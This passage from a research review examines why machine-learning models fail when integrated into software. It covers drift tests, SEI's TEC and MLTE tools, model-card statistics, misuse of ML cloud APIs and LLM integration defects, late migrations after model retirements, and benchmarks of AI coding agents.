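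This check works mainly because the form has a field for the unit, which the teams left out of their January agreement. The program compares only what people typed, so if the engineer doesn't know the unit and copies the data scientist's answer, the fields match even though the system still sends cents. If one person types "euro" and the other "EUR", the program raises a false alarm, unless the form offers a fixed list. The designers also have to anticipate which fields are needed. Without a field for the period, a descriptor with a feature called "average spending" won't show that one side averages over 30 days and the other over 30 payments.

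Much of the missing information can't be checked automatically. A program can compare two amounts of memory, two version numbers or two distributions, but it can't check whether a data scientist has understood the business goal. Based on a rough sorting of the 34 kinds of missing information from the interviews, a program could compare about 30% of the 232 pieces, or about 40% if interface specifications are included. The rest, such as test cases, the reasons for design decisions and advice on how to read the model's output, helps only if somebody writes it down and somebody else uses it.

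### A drift check, worked through

For the most ambitious condition in the plan, Lewis and colleagues sketch a tool that would read the training data's distribution from its descriptor and use a chi-square test to compare it with the data arriving in the running system. The test measures how far observed counts are from expected counts.

Suppose a model learned to recognise vehicles from a set of images, 80% taken by day and 20% at night. The tool takes 100 images from the running system and finds 60 taken by day and 40 at night.

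1. If the mix had stayed the same, we would expect about 80 day images and 20 night images.
2. Each count is off by 20, and 20 squared is 400.
3. Dividing by the expected counts gives 400/80 = 5 for day and 400/20 = 20 for night. The same error counts for more in the rarer group.
4. The sum, 25, is the chi-square statistic.
5. With two groups, random variation alone would push the statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Since 25 is far above that, the tool raises an alarm.

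The result depends heavily on how many images the tool examines.

| Operational images | Share taken at night | Chi-square statistic | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | No |
| 100 | 27% | 3.1 | No |
| 100 | 40% | 25 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 21% | 6.25 | Yes |

With ten images, the test misses a doubling of the share of night images, and the sample is too small for the 3.84 threshold to be reliable. With 10,000 images, it detects a change of one percentage point, which hardly any user of the model would notice. To get useful alarms, an operator has to decide how large a change matters, because the 5% threshold doesn't specify that.

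The test also assumes that the operational images are independent draws from whatever the camera sees, but cameras send images in sequence. If this one sends an image a minute, 100 consecutive images cover less than two hours and may all show daylight. Such a sample would again give a statistic of 25, so the tool would raise an alarm on an ordinary day. Even with independent draws, running the test every hour at the 5% level will produce about 1.2 false alarms a day.

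Someone also has to know which images were taken by day and which at night. A timestamp may be enough for this, but for many important properties, such as how dirty the lens is, the running system records nothing that the tool could count.

#### What the drift check misses

An alarm means that the mix of day and night images has changed, which may or may not reduce accuracy. If the model is right about 95% of day images and 70% of night images, a drop in the share of day images from 80% to 60% lowers its accuracy from 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90% to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85%. If it is equally accurate on both, its overall accuracy doesn't change and the alarm is a distraction.

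The test can also miss a harmful change, which is worse than a false alarm. If fog arrives and the day and night shares stay at 80 and 20, the statistic is zero. The test also uses only inputs, so it can't detect a change in the right answer for a given input. When criminals begin to trick cardholders into approving payments themselves, the fraudulent payments may look much like the genuine ones the model was trained on, so recall drops while the distribution of inputs barely changes.

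Still, a check of this kind would have helped in several of the cases above. It would probably have caught the old counts that the nightly summary fed to the fraud detector, because far more payments would have arrived with a count of 0 than in training. The test can also run before the handover. In the form-reading example, 92.5% of the data scientist's forms were typed, against a quarter of those in the engineer's office. A hundred forms from that office would give a statistic of about 657, and the engineer would know before integrating the model that the promised 92% accuracy came from a different mix of forms.

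### From descriptors to negotiated tests

No team had yet used a descriptor when Lewis and colleagues reported their first interview and survey results in 2021. Those results therefore could not show that better communication and automated detection can help, although the paper concluded that they "demonstrate" this. The next steps were to develop the descriptors, validate them in industry and build them into tools.

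The descriptors later appeared in an open-source tool called TEC. CMU SEI lists eight, one for each category of missing information from the interviews and one for the code that prepares the data. The tool's page describes what each descriptor contains and how to install the software, but reports no trial with users. Lewis's slides for a defence industry conference in August 2024 gave TEC little more than a line and were mostly about a newer tool, Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE).

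MLTE came out of a collaboration between the SEI and the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. A descriptor records a fact that somebody already has. MLTE has people agree on a requirement and then measures whether the model meets it. In the version that Maffey and colleagues described in 2023, the work goes as follows:

1. The model's developers and the people who will use it meet and agree on an accuracy goal and a way to measure it.
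2. The developers train and test the model until it beats the agreed baseline.
3. Everyone meets again to settle the requirements that depend on the surrounding system, such as speed, robustness and cost.
4. The developers write a test for each requirement, consisting of a measurement and a rule for which results are acceptable, and run the tests.
5. The software gathers the results into a report for everyone involved.

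In the current MLTE documentation (version 2.6.0), negotiation throughout development replaces the two fixed meetings, and developers can search and contribute to a new catalogue of example tests. Brower-Sinning and colleagues had wanted more examples there for model developers with no training in software architecture.

The engineer could mention the overloaded fraud reviewers' daily capacity at a meeting, and the team could turn it into a limit on the share of transactions that score above 0.8. Each requirement on MLTE's *negotiation card*, the form that records such agreements, has an ID that links it to its tests. The replacement model would then fail the test for that limit before release.

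A descriptor could not have done this, because nobody knew how many transactions the new model would flag until somebody ran it. The weakness is that only requirements raised at the meeting get tests. A marketing team that quietly takes fraud scores from a log would not be invited, so its requirements would go untested.

#### What users of MLTE have reported

Maffey and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed an empirical evaluation and planned to interview practitioners about how their organisations currently test models and how MLTE would fit in. Lewis reports in slides that the Army centre uses MLTE in developing models, with "very positive feedback and results", but gives no figures, and the centre helped build the tool. In a 2025 podcast from the Software Engineering Institute, researchers from both organisations were still presenting MLTE as new. Outside the Army, *A Data Annotation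 Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025), a proposal for writing down requirements on labelled data, cites the negotiation card, but this is a sign of researchers' interest and only weak evidence of use.

In US defence projects, contractors test a model, government developers test the system that contains it, and military testers then try the system in the field. These groups work separately, so a fault in the model may surface only in the field, after months of work. Lewis planned to extend MLTE to all three stages and proposed measuring whether this shortened the time between the government developers declaring a system ready and the system passing its last field test.

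This is a better measure than satisfaction because it has a start date and an end date. But Lewis expected to save time partly by dropping unnecessary field tests, and a project that dropped necessary ones would look just as quick. The time would need to be reported with a second measure, such as the number of faults users found in the following year.

Any improvement would also be hard to interpret, because MLTE combines a form, a set of automatic tests and several meetings. If a team adopts it and has fewer failures, the form may have supplied a missing fact, as the first view predicts. The tests may instead have caught something nobody could have known. Or the improvement may have come simply from the data scientist and the engineer meeting in the first month instead of the fifth, which is the remedy the third view would suggest.

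### Who writes the documents

Most of the missing information has to be passed on in documents, so it matters whether people write them. The best counts are of model cards, which are standard summaries of what a model does, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it falls short. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted the cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them had a card. The paper gives this share as 44.2%, but its counts work out to 42.8%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

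The cards were often thin. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained.

| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Engineers integrating a model most need its evaluation and limitations, which are usually missing from the cards. Only 37.8% of the evaluation sections discussed the test data, so about 6% of all cards had a section that did. The real share may be somewhat higher, because a keyword search can miss information under an unusual heading. The engineer with the scanned forms, who needed to know that nearly all the test forms were typed, would probably have found nothing about the test data in the evaluation section.

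Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 contained text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. Software can fill in what it already records, such as energy use, library versions or memory, but not why a data scientist discarded certain payments. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) make a related point in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*. Nobody can work out from the finished system how people labelled the data or what reviews took place, so somebody has to write this down at the time.

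The figures are four years old, and the number of models on the site was then doubling every 22 weeks, so they describe a small part of what is there now. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) presents a pipeline for scoring model cards in real time, which should make newer counts easier. Open models are also a poor guide to companies, where integrators can talk to the model team in person. IBM's FactSheets, a template that covers testing, deployment and monitoring as well as training, would suit an integrator better than a model card, but there is no public collection of them on that scale. The same is true of data contracts, agreements about the format and meaning of the data that one team supplies to another.

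#### Why they stop halfway

The evidence from inside companies comes from interviews. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 people working on such documentation at AI platform companies, large technology corporations and consulting firms. They grouped the obstacles into those about why to document, how to do it, and what to include.

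Some companies could not see a return on the effort of writing documentation, and a startup founder called it a "luxury". Documents did not count towards promotion, and engineers preferred to build things. One person who led documentation work at a large company said that practitioners who already have the knowledge in their heads ask, "why do I have to take the time to write it?"

That is a reasonable question for the writer to ask, since the benefit goes mostly to a reader in another team. It also suggests that the problem is more a lack of incentive than a lack of information. The data scientist has the fact and knows that a document should contain it, but nobody rewards the half hour it takes to write, which a manager could change but a better template would not.

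Participants did report benefits. One engineer said that looking up earlier work saved a lot of time, and after one product manager described using model cards, other teams asked for advice. Chang and Custis work for the Partnership on AI, which runs a project that promotes documentation, and they recruited people who already worked on it. The sample therefore probably leans towards enthusiasts, which makes the complaints more credible than the praise.

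### Who reads them

A document that contains the needed fact can also go unread. At the semiconductor company, two of the 12 practitioners told Azamnouri and colleagues that people who integrate the software sometimes skip the requirements or specifications, and that the software and the model then don't fit together. An ML engineer said the team wrote its documentation mainly for itself and close collaborators, and that the outside parties who integrated the software rarely consulted it.

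This is a serious problem for the first view, because the information was available in this case. The failure happens whether or not a file that nobody opens counts as "shared", which is partly a matter of definition.

Only two people made these complaints, though, and both were describing someone else's behaviour. The integrators might reply that documents written for insiders leave out what outsiders need to know. Four participants in the same study complained that documentation was insufficient. A data scientist said it often didn't explain why the team had prepared the data in a certain way or chosen a certain kind of model. Another worked with a large shared database that used numbers for types of measurement without clearly explaining which number meant what. Integrators who have found a few documents like that may reasonably stop reading them.

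The company's teams used data contracts, records of design decisions, formal interface descriptions, wikis, slide decks and milestone reports. Some people also kept private notes, and a few thought their systems needed hardly any documentation. Complaints persisted alongside the data contracts, but this does not show that the contracts fail. There may have been more complaints before the teams had them, and nobody recorded how many.

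An automatic check compares two descriptors every time, so an integrator who ignores the manual is still warned about a mismatch between euros and cents. But the check helps only with the 30% to 40% of missing information that a program can compare. It also requires the data scientist to have filled in the descriptor, so the problem of incentives remains.

### Counting failures before and after

No controlled or before-and-after study appears to have shown that any of these documents or checks reduces integration failures. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI, eight of which came with evidence about putting them into practice. From these and 14 further studies, they concluded that weak incentives, poor communication and a bad fit with daily work often keep the benefits from appearing. They chose their sources for relevance rather than searching exhaustively,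 and they excluded papers on software that supports documentation, so their review does not cover tools like TEC.

The second half of Liang's study comes closest to an experiment. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose pages they did not change. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately relative to the others.

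The comparison group makes this much stronger evidence than an interview, and 40 minutes is little time. But the researchers counted downloads, and a good card may persuade more people to try a model, including people it doesn't suit. Failed integrations could then rise along with downloads. To learn whether the card helped, researchers would have to ask people who downloaded the model whether it worked in their software.

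The semiconductor company's 100-hour task that took two hours does concern integration, but the remedy was a conversation, with no document or tool involved.

In *CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, a doctoral proposal at the CAIN conference on AI engineering, Azamnouri (2025) observed that many papers recommend ways for these teams to work together but that few people have tried the recommendations to see how well they work. The proposal was to build guidelines and tools and help teams choose among them. The semiconductor study that Azamnouri led in 2026 collected more interviews and did not test any remedy.

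*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) is a study of a single ML pipeline in the public sector. The researchers reconstructed 17 episodes from the project's files, then interviewed the six people most involved in August and September 2026, including two software engineers, a data engineer and two political scientists. After some open questions, they showed each person three to five of the episodes and asked for corrections. This is a better way to find out what went unwritten than relying on memory, because people's accounts can be compared with the files. However, the study covers only one project, and the researchers did not introduce a template or a check to see what would change.

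#### What a test would take

Trials may be lacking partly because they would need to be large. Suppose that 40% of handovers run into an integration fault and that a negotiation card would halve this to 20%, a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 handovers with the card and 80 without. Few companies have 160 comparable handovers in a year. Detecting a smaller benefit would take many more, and the teams without the card would have to avoid copying the idea.

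An easier test would use failures that have already happened. Researchers could take a set of projects, some of which had integration faults, and ask people who do not know the outcomes to fill in the descriptors using only what was on record before integration. They would then run the checks and count how many faults the checks flagged and how many sound projects they flagged by mistake. The projects would have to come from outside the SEI's study because the SEI planned to derive its conditions from its own 140 mismatches, and testing the checks on those would be like testing a model on its training data.

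## Whether the failures remain when the roles are merged or no data scientist is present

If the boundary between data scientists and software engineers causes the failures, removing it should make them rarer. The payment service could remove it by hiring people who can both train the fraud model and build it into the payment system, by leaving the model to its software engineers, or by buying fraud scores from another company. Researchers have studied all three arrangements, but none of the studies below compares the resulting failures with those of projects split between two teams.

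### One person with both skills

Practitioners whom Nahar's team interviewed in 28 organisations disagreed about whether data scientists should do engineering work at all. The argument for combining the jobs is mainly that it reduces waiting. For example, adding a new feature to a fraud model, such as the age of the cardholder's account, might require a database specialist to supply the value, a software engineer to compute it in the live system, and operations staff to release the change. If each job takes a day but first waits a week because the specialist has other work, the feature goes live after about 24 days, only three of which were spent working on it. A data scientist who could do all three jobs at half the specialists' speed would need six days. The person who defined the feature would also write the live version, so they wouldn't have to explain it to anyone else.

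People who would rather give data scientists engineering support reply that few can do both jobs well. They argue that someone doing both may work at less than half speed, and that slow work is a smaller risk than a live system that fails at the evening peak. The machine learning engineers who did not know what overfitting was had the combined title but only one of the skills. The data scientists in Mailach and Siegmund's talks who deployed their own models had no time left for new ones.

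A common compromise is a shared platform. Engineers build tools for storing, testing and releasing models, and data scientists use them without help. This removes the wait for each release but keeps the division between the roles, which now falls at the platform instead of within each project. Engineers still have to know what data scientists need, and data scientists still have to understand what the platform does to their models.

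Universities seem to be preparing students to cooperate across roles more than to fill a merged one. Kahani and Jaskolka base their list of topics on the premise that software engineers need not train models from scratch but will often work with specialists who do.

Neither side of the dispute has a comparison of outcomes between merged and separate roles. In five of the 28 organisations a single team or person did everything, but the interviewers collected difficulties and did not count failures. Counting ML mismatches would not settle the question either. If one person calculates a feature differently in the notebook and in the live system, the fraud model has the same training-serving skew as it would with two people. But this would not count as a mismatch, because no colleague could have shared the missing fact, so merging the roles could reduce the number of mismatches without reducing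 the number of failures.

#### What employers ask for

Job advertisements show which arrangement employers want, but not how well it works. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026) collected 500 advertisements for machine learning jobs and 500 for software engineering jobs, taking 100 of each kind from each of five continents. Two people and a language model independently judged whether the employer in each advertisement asked for collaboration or communication skills, and the majority decided.

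About half of the machine learning advertisements (256) were for ML or AI engineers, 97 were for data scientists, and 33 were for people who run the infrastructure for models. Employers thus appear to want many people whose title falls between data scientist and software engineer. But the researchers searched for the words "machine learning" and "ML", which favours titles that contain them. *Prompt Engineer* (2025), an analysis of advertisements from April 2025 for five named jobs, counted 5,524 for data scientists and 1,958 for machine learning engineers. The difference in search methods could easily explain this reversal.

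Employers who hire one person for both modelling and engineering still seem to expect that person to work with people in other roles, though not necessarily data scientists. Employers asked for collaboration in 443 machine learning advertisements. In 267 of these (60%), they asked for work across roles, for example with software engineers, product managers or business experts, while only 125 (28%) mentioned ordinary teamwork. The share asking for work across roles was 54% among advertisements for ML and AI engineers.

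A written handover depends on written communication, but only 67 of the 500 machine learning advertisements mentioned that skill, which included documentation and technical reports. Employers may assume that applicants can write, and the software that sorted the phrases missed some of them by design. Still, the figure is consistent with the complaint in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* that companies do not reward people for writing documents.

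Employers asked for collaboration skills slightly more often in software engineering advertisements than in machine learning ones (91% against 89%), and likewise for communication skills (76% against 72%). These differences are small enough to be chance. If machine learning created unusual trouble between colleagues, we might expect employers to ask for these skills more often when hiring for it. The advertisements are weak evidence against such trouble, because recruiters use stock phrases, and more than half of the advertisements listing communication skills did not specify whom the person would communicate with.

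### Products built mostly by software engineers

For *The Product Beyond the Model*, researchers looked for complete products that ordinary people use and that contain a model, rather than the notebooks, homework and demonstrations that fill most collections of ML code. They report starting with more than half a million GitHub projects, although their table of steps starts at 430,902. They used programs to remove projects with no user interface or no sign of machine learning, which left 11,257. They then inspected about 4,000 of these by hand and found 262 products, including an app that identifies plants from photos and a video-conferencing system that can recognise facial expressions.

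The researchers analysed 30 of the 262 products in detail. Most of the main contributors were software engineers. The researchers could classify everyone in 16 of the products, and nine of those had only software engineers. The typical failure at a handover between data scientists and software engineers could hardly occur in those nine. They looked for good engineering practice rather than for such failures.

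| Practice | Products that followed it |
|---|---|
| Tests of the ordinary software | 23 of 30 |
| Tests of the model | 8 of 30 |
| Checks on incoming data | 2 of 30 |
| Monitoring of the model in use | 1 of 30 |
| Fully automated training, for products that trained a model | 4 of 17 |
| Good documentation of the model, for products that trained one | 1 of 17 |

We would expect the contrast between the first two rows if software engineers applied their own standards and had nobody to teach them the data scientist's. Of the eight products that did test the model, three tested it like ordinary code, requiring particular predictions to match expected values. The confusion between a test set and a test case can therefore appear even when no data scientist is present.

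However, a missing practice is not a failure. In 13 of the 30 products, the model was optional, and 23 products only displayed the model's predictions and left any decision to the user. The video-conferencing system, for example, does little harm if it mistakes a frown for a smile. The makers of such products may have sensibly decided that monitoring was not worth the effort, and most earned no income from their products. About half of the products used only models trained by someone else, so some of the testing may have taken place elsewhere. Data scientists may have tested other models on their own computers without leaving a trace in the repository.

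The researchers also examined how often ML code and other code changed together. If the model were a well-separated component, most changes would affect only one of them. The researchers divided the observed rate of joint changes by the rate expected if programmers had edited files at random. In 12 of the 30 products, the two kinds of code changed together frequently. In the other 18, they changed together less often than random editing would produce, but still more often than the researchers expected of separate components.

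In one case, a program that recognises spoken keywords, the training script directly updates a button on the screen when the model makes a prediction. Anybody who changes the button has to change the training script too. Two separate teams would probably have agreed on an interface, because neither could have worked without one, whereas one person can leave the parts tangled until the product grows. This fits Conway's law, since the code has no boundary where the people have none. It suggests that merging the roles has a drawback of its own. It also gives limited support to the view that models are hard to separate from other code, because 18 of the products had at least partial separation.

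### A model bought through an interface

The payment service could also stop training models and send each payment to another company, which returns a fraud score. Nobody would have to hand over files or rewrite data preparation, and the interface would have written documentation. The other company would do all the difficult statistical work.

In *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* (2021), Wan, Liu and colleagues examined 360 GitHub applications that called Google or Amazon services for images, speech or text. They used the August 2020 versions, which predate the widespread use of general language models. Developers had reported very few problems with how they used these services, so the researchers read the code and ran tests to check whether each suspected misuse made the application less accurate, slower or more expensive. They found at least one misuse in 247 of the 360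 applications, or 69% (their table gives 249).

The most instructive misuses involved calling the wrong service. Whats-In-Your-Fridge, an application that suggests recipes from a photo of the inside of a refrigerator, missed most of the food because its developer had used a service that classifies an image as a whole instead of one that detects each object in it. Five of the 57 applications that used either service had chosen the wrong one. Google also offered one service for reading short text in images and another for long documents. On handwritten paragraphs, the first made errors in about 18% of cases and the second almost none, but the documentation did not explain this clearly. A data scientist would probably have measured the difference before choosing, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from unclear documentation and how much from a lack of data science skill.

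These cases are a small part of the total. The most common misuse, in 206 of the 360 applications (57%), was sending input to the service without checking or converting it first, which can cause an error. The second most common, in 106 applications, was sending images at needlessly high resolution, which only slowed the application down. A careful programmer checks inputs to any outside service, whether or not it uses a model. The headline figure therefore includes a few misunderstandings about what a model does and many ordinary omissions. Wan and colleagues also could not check how seriously people used the applications.

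Later studies have identified more kinds of misuse. *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (2025) lists 20 kinds and 290 occurrences, based on an analysis of 87 of the 377 projects sampled. The 50 practitioners surveyed for the study blamed the misuses on poor understanding and poor documentation. *MLmisFinder* (2026) describes a tool that automatically searches for seven of the kinds. Across 817 systems, developers had widely neglected to monitor data drift and to check the structure of incoming data. As with the open-source products, these missing precautions do no harm until the data change.

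#### Products with a language model inside

A general language model accepts almost any text and can return almost any text, so its interface is much looser than that of an image-labeling service. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the May 2024 versions of 100 open-source applications. Each combined a language model with a database that finds documents relevant to the user's question. The application then adds these documents to the prompt it sends to the model.

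Their definition of an integration failure resembles the SEI's definition of an ML mismatch. Each component meets its own specification, but the components fail together, and changing only how they interact could reduce the problem. They excluded cases that only retraining the model could fix. By definition, then, every failure in the collection has a remedy on the buyer's side, just as every SEI mismatch can be remedied by sharing information.

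The researchers started from more than 3,000 reports of problems, confirmed 320 defects by checking repairs or reproducing the fault, and then searched all 100 applications for similar ones. They found 546 defects of 18 types in total, and 77 applications had more than three types.

| Defect | Share of the 100 applications | Cause given by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the model can exceed its length limit | 85% | Misunderstood interface |
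| No check on the format of the input | 83% | Misunderstood interface |
| Prompt leaves out context that the model needs | 77% | Unsystematic prompts |
| Database returns imprecise material | 45% | Unsystematic prompts |
| Poor management of the conversation's history | 44% | Neglect of the surrounding software |
| Model's answer is in a format that the software cannot use | 26% | Misunderstood interface |
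| Prompt does not forbid unwanted behaviour | 14% | Neglect of the surrounding software |

A chatbot for workplace discussions stored the details of an email about a meeting. When the user later asked about the meeting, the chatbot found the right email, but its answer included a plan for an annual gathering that the email did not mention. Shao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to answer precisely according to the file would have made such errors less common, though developers would naturally blame the model.

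Wan's 69% is the share of applications with at least one misuse, while the 77% is the share with more than three types of defect, in a different kind of application. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that language models are harder to integrate. Some of the defects had not bothered any user enough to report them. Around 40% of the applications were less than a year old, and all were open source, so we can infer little from them about a bank's customer service system.

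*LLM Code Smells* (2026) describes nine bad practices in how programs call language models and reports how common they are in 692 projects. *LIDL* (2026) presents a tool for locating integration defects, which it treats as often arising from the interaction between code and model rather than from a mistake in the code alone. The first study measures practices that make a program fragile, not failures, and neither study compares applications with and without a data scientist on the team.

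#### Engineers who test a model like a program

Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 managers, engineers, data scientists and researchers at Microsoft who were adding language models to products. They also emailed a survey to 12,878 employees, of whom 332 answered, 182 of them about language models. The response rate was under 3%, so the survey's percentages are only a rough guide, even to practice at Microsoft.

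One interviewee often met engineers who expected a model to pass every item in a benchmark, as a program must pass all its tests. The interviewee considered 63 failures in a benchmark acceptable because they show the system's limits. This is the disagreement about standards described in the second view, and it remained even though the model was bought. An engineer who calls a model over the internet still has to decide which answers are satisfactory.

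Data scientists could help with this even though they had not trained the model. About a third of respondents (33.5%) had involved data scientists in writing tests, and nearly all of those respondents found it useful. An engineer on a team without a data scientist said that nobody understood what was going wrong or how to fix it, and added, "we don't have a data scientist on the crew". This is the clearest account in these studies of what a team loses without a data scientist, but it comes from one engineer, and the researchers did not compare the products of teams with and without data scientists.

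#### What the buyer cannot know

A software engineer can at least ask a data scientist at the same company, but a buyer may have nobody to ask. Three kinds of information matter most.

Wan and colleagues point out that a model's training data determines which inputs suit it. Cameras produce images in many formats, but developers train image models on collections with much less variety. Similarly, an online payment service would want to know if the seller of fraud scores had trained its model on payments in physical shops. The seller may regard its training data as a trade secret, and some of the services in the 2025 study of misuses did not even disclose which model they used.

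A seller's advertised accuracy of 92% has the same weakness as the 92% in the scanned forms example, where nearly all the test forms were typed. The buyer cannot inspect the seller's test data but can replace it. With 400 of its own forms, correctly labelled, the office would measure an accuracy of about 65%, with a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points. That is easily precise enough to reveal the problem before the office signs a contract, without any information from the seller.

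The same approach is harder with a language model, because many different answers to a question may be acceptable. About half of the respondents in the Microsoft survey reported a significant gap between their measurements before release and in live use. Privacy rules also kept developers from reading customers' conversations, so they had to infer quality from indirect signs, such as how often the model apologised.

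A seller can replace the model behind an interface while every input and output keeps its name and format. Quality can also change when nobody intended to change the model, as Anthropic's routing faults showed. The payment service could protect itself by sending the same 1,000 old payments to the seller every night. If 20 of them score above 0.8 on Monday and 50 do on Tuesday, something has changed at the seller's end, provided the stored payments include any card history that the model uses. This check detects a change within a day but doesn't identify the reason for it.

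Changing a model can create a lot of work for a team even when it knows the date in advance. An interviewee at Microsoft said that each change meant repeating the tests, trying again to provoke harmful answers, getting approval from a safety board, and comparing the old and new versions on real users.

#### Changes that sellers announced

Sellers of language models do announce one kind of change, the date they will shut down an old model. This provides an unusual test of the missing-information view, because everyone can read the announcement. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes in which developers moved from a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model to another. Of 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects between 2024 and 2026, 5,139 matched an official retirement. Two people read a sample of 300 and judged that only 62% were real moves away from a retired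 model, so Kim corrected the estimates.

An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. Kim's summary describes these applications as having already started to fail, but the readers labelled only 40% of the real moves made after shutdown as repairs to a live system. They labelled 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault and 14% as tidying of a list of models. If those shares hold generally, about a third of all moves (0.82 × 0.40) were late repairs of something that had broken.

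Even the 82% is probably too high for developers in general. Kim searched for changes whose descriptions named the old model along with words such as "retired" or "shutdown", or an error that means the model no longer exists. This search would miss a developer who switched early and described the change as "use newer model". It would also miss an application that broke and was never repaired, which could bias the figure in the opposite direction.

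The length of notice seems to matter. OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring its Assistants API, and about 14% of the moves were late. For three Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice, 86% to 97% were late. But 97% were also late for an OpenAI model with 183 days' notice. Moving away from the Assistants API required developers to rewrite part of their program, which may have made them plan ahead, whereas replacing a model can mean changing one name in one line. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and late moves was moderate (−0.53) and could be due to chance.

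The harm was also not always immediately apparent. The readers checked 180 moves for this and found that the program had hidden the error in 14 of them. One application for identifying dog breeds kept running after its model was gone and identified every dog as a Golden Retriever.

The facts were public in these cases, so better documentation from the seller would not have been enough. Kim found that some developers learned of a retirement only from the error message, and notes that the seller's warning goes to the person who opened the account, who may be a contractor who has since left. This fits the third view's point about work that nobody owns. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Earlier studies that Kim cites found that programmers often ignore warnings about functions due to be removed from a library, but in that case they can keep using an old copy of the library.

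Buyers have little bargaining power with model sellers. Only 8% of the moves that named a new model went to a different seller. A data scientist in another department may refuse a request, but engineers can at least explain their objection to that person. Buying a model replaces the boundary between data scientists and engineers with a harder one between seller and buyer, where less information is shared and there are fewer people to contact.

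### Handing the work to an AI agent

AI coding agents could do much of what software engineers do at a handover, such as rewriting a feature for the live system or checking that a model's inputs have the right format. Developers already use them for related work. In Kim's collection, 43% of the code changes listed an AI coding assistant as co-author.

*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can change the way an ML project prepares data, trains, runs or monitors a model. It has 212 tasks generated from 31 public ML projects. Each task comes with a written request, a correct solution, and a plausible but faulty one. In one kind of faulty solution, the program computes a feature differently in training and in live use. The tests have to pass the correct solution and fail the faulty one. The best of the six agents solved 31.2% of the tasks and passed 68.7% of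 the individual tests.

The second figure overstates the agent's performance, because 736 of the 1,299 tests in the main evaluation only check that the agent has not broken something that already worked. An agent that changed nothing should pass all of those and score 57%. The 31.2% is more useful, but it comes from tests that the researchers generated, and the request given to the agent left out the details of what the tests would check. An agent in a company could ask a question or run the system to see what happened.

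The agents failed most of the tasks even though the requests included the reason for the change, the relevant parts of the project, the constraints and the existing behaviour to preserve. Few of the handovers that practitioners described were so complete. This matters for the missing-information view because it means either that the requests still lacked something important or that having the facts was not enough.

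Agents also make mistakes at interfaces between ordinary components. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) classifies faults in code written by AI, including 36 cases in which the model called the wrong function and 32 in which it called the right one with the wrong values. One developer found that an AI assistant had called a function that selects relevant passages instead of one that selects passages, and wrote that the fault was partly "my poor review skills". The wrong function existed and ran, so nothing in the code's wording revealed the error. The assistant had made a wrong assumption about a component somebody else built, and the developer responsible for the code missed it.

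Neither these studies nor the paper on LinkedIn's agents measures failures in running systems after an agent has done the work of a data scientist or an engineer. An agent that does both jobs could keep the definition of a feature the same in the notebook and the live system. It could also base both versions on the same wrong assumption and write a test that passes anyway.

### What survives without the boundary

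These cases give mixed support to the missing-information view. Some buyers lacked facts that only the seller had, such as which of two services could read long documents. But sellers normally publish shutdown dates and the length limits that most of Shao's applications did not respect. People also need a reason to look for a fact and time to act on it.

The difference in professional standards is the problem that most clearly remains when the roles are merged or no data scientist is present. Engineers treated model tests as pass-or-fail in open-source products with hardly any data scientists, and at Microsoft with models their teams had not trained. This counts against a version of the second view in which the two groups simply misunderstand each other's words. It supports a version in which engineers have learned one way of judging software and now need another, which they could learn from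 a course as well as from a colleague.

The evidence on the third view is thin where it matters most, because nobody has counted failures in merged teams, which would directly test whether team boundaries cause them. The open-source products show that the absence of silos is not enough for good practice. Their contributors freely changed both kinds of code, but most of them still did not test the model.

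Problems with the model itself appear in all three arrangements, as the fourth view predicts. A person with both skills can still produce skew, a small group can still couple a model too tightly to a button, and a buyer can still receive answers in a format the software cannot read. But many of the most frequent defects, such as unchecked inputs and model names written directly into the code, would also be faults in a program without a model. These defects fit the fifth view better, though the studies examined source code, not outages.

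The projects in each comparison also differ in much more than whether the roles are separate. Most of the open-source products had small groups of contributors, and few tried to make money. Half of the applications in Shao's sample had fewer than about 6,500 lines of code. The Microsoft teams had a large company's test tools and safety staff. A product made by separate model and product teams will usually be older, larger and more important to its owner, and any of these differences could make failures more or less likely.

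How researchers look for faults matters as much. Shao and colleagues spent about eight person-months searching 100 applications, including for defects that no user had noticed, while interviews about two-team projects capture only the problems people remember. An equally thorough search of code from separate data science and engineering teams might also find more than three types of defect in three-quarters of the products. Without that comparison, the 77% does not establish whether working without a data scientist makes integration better or worse.
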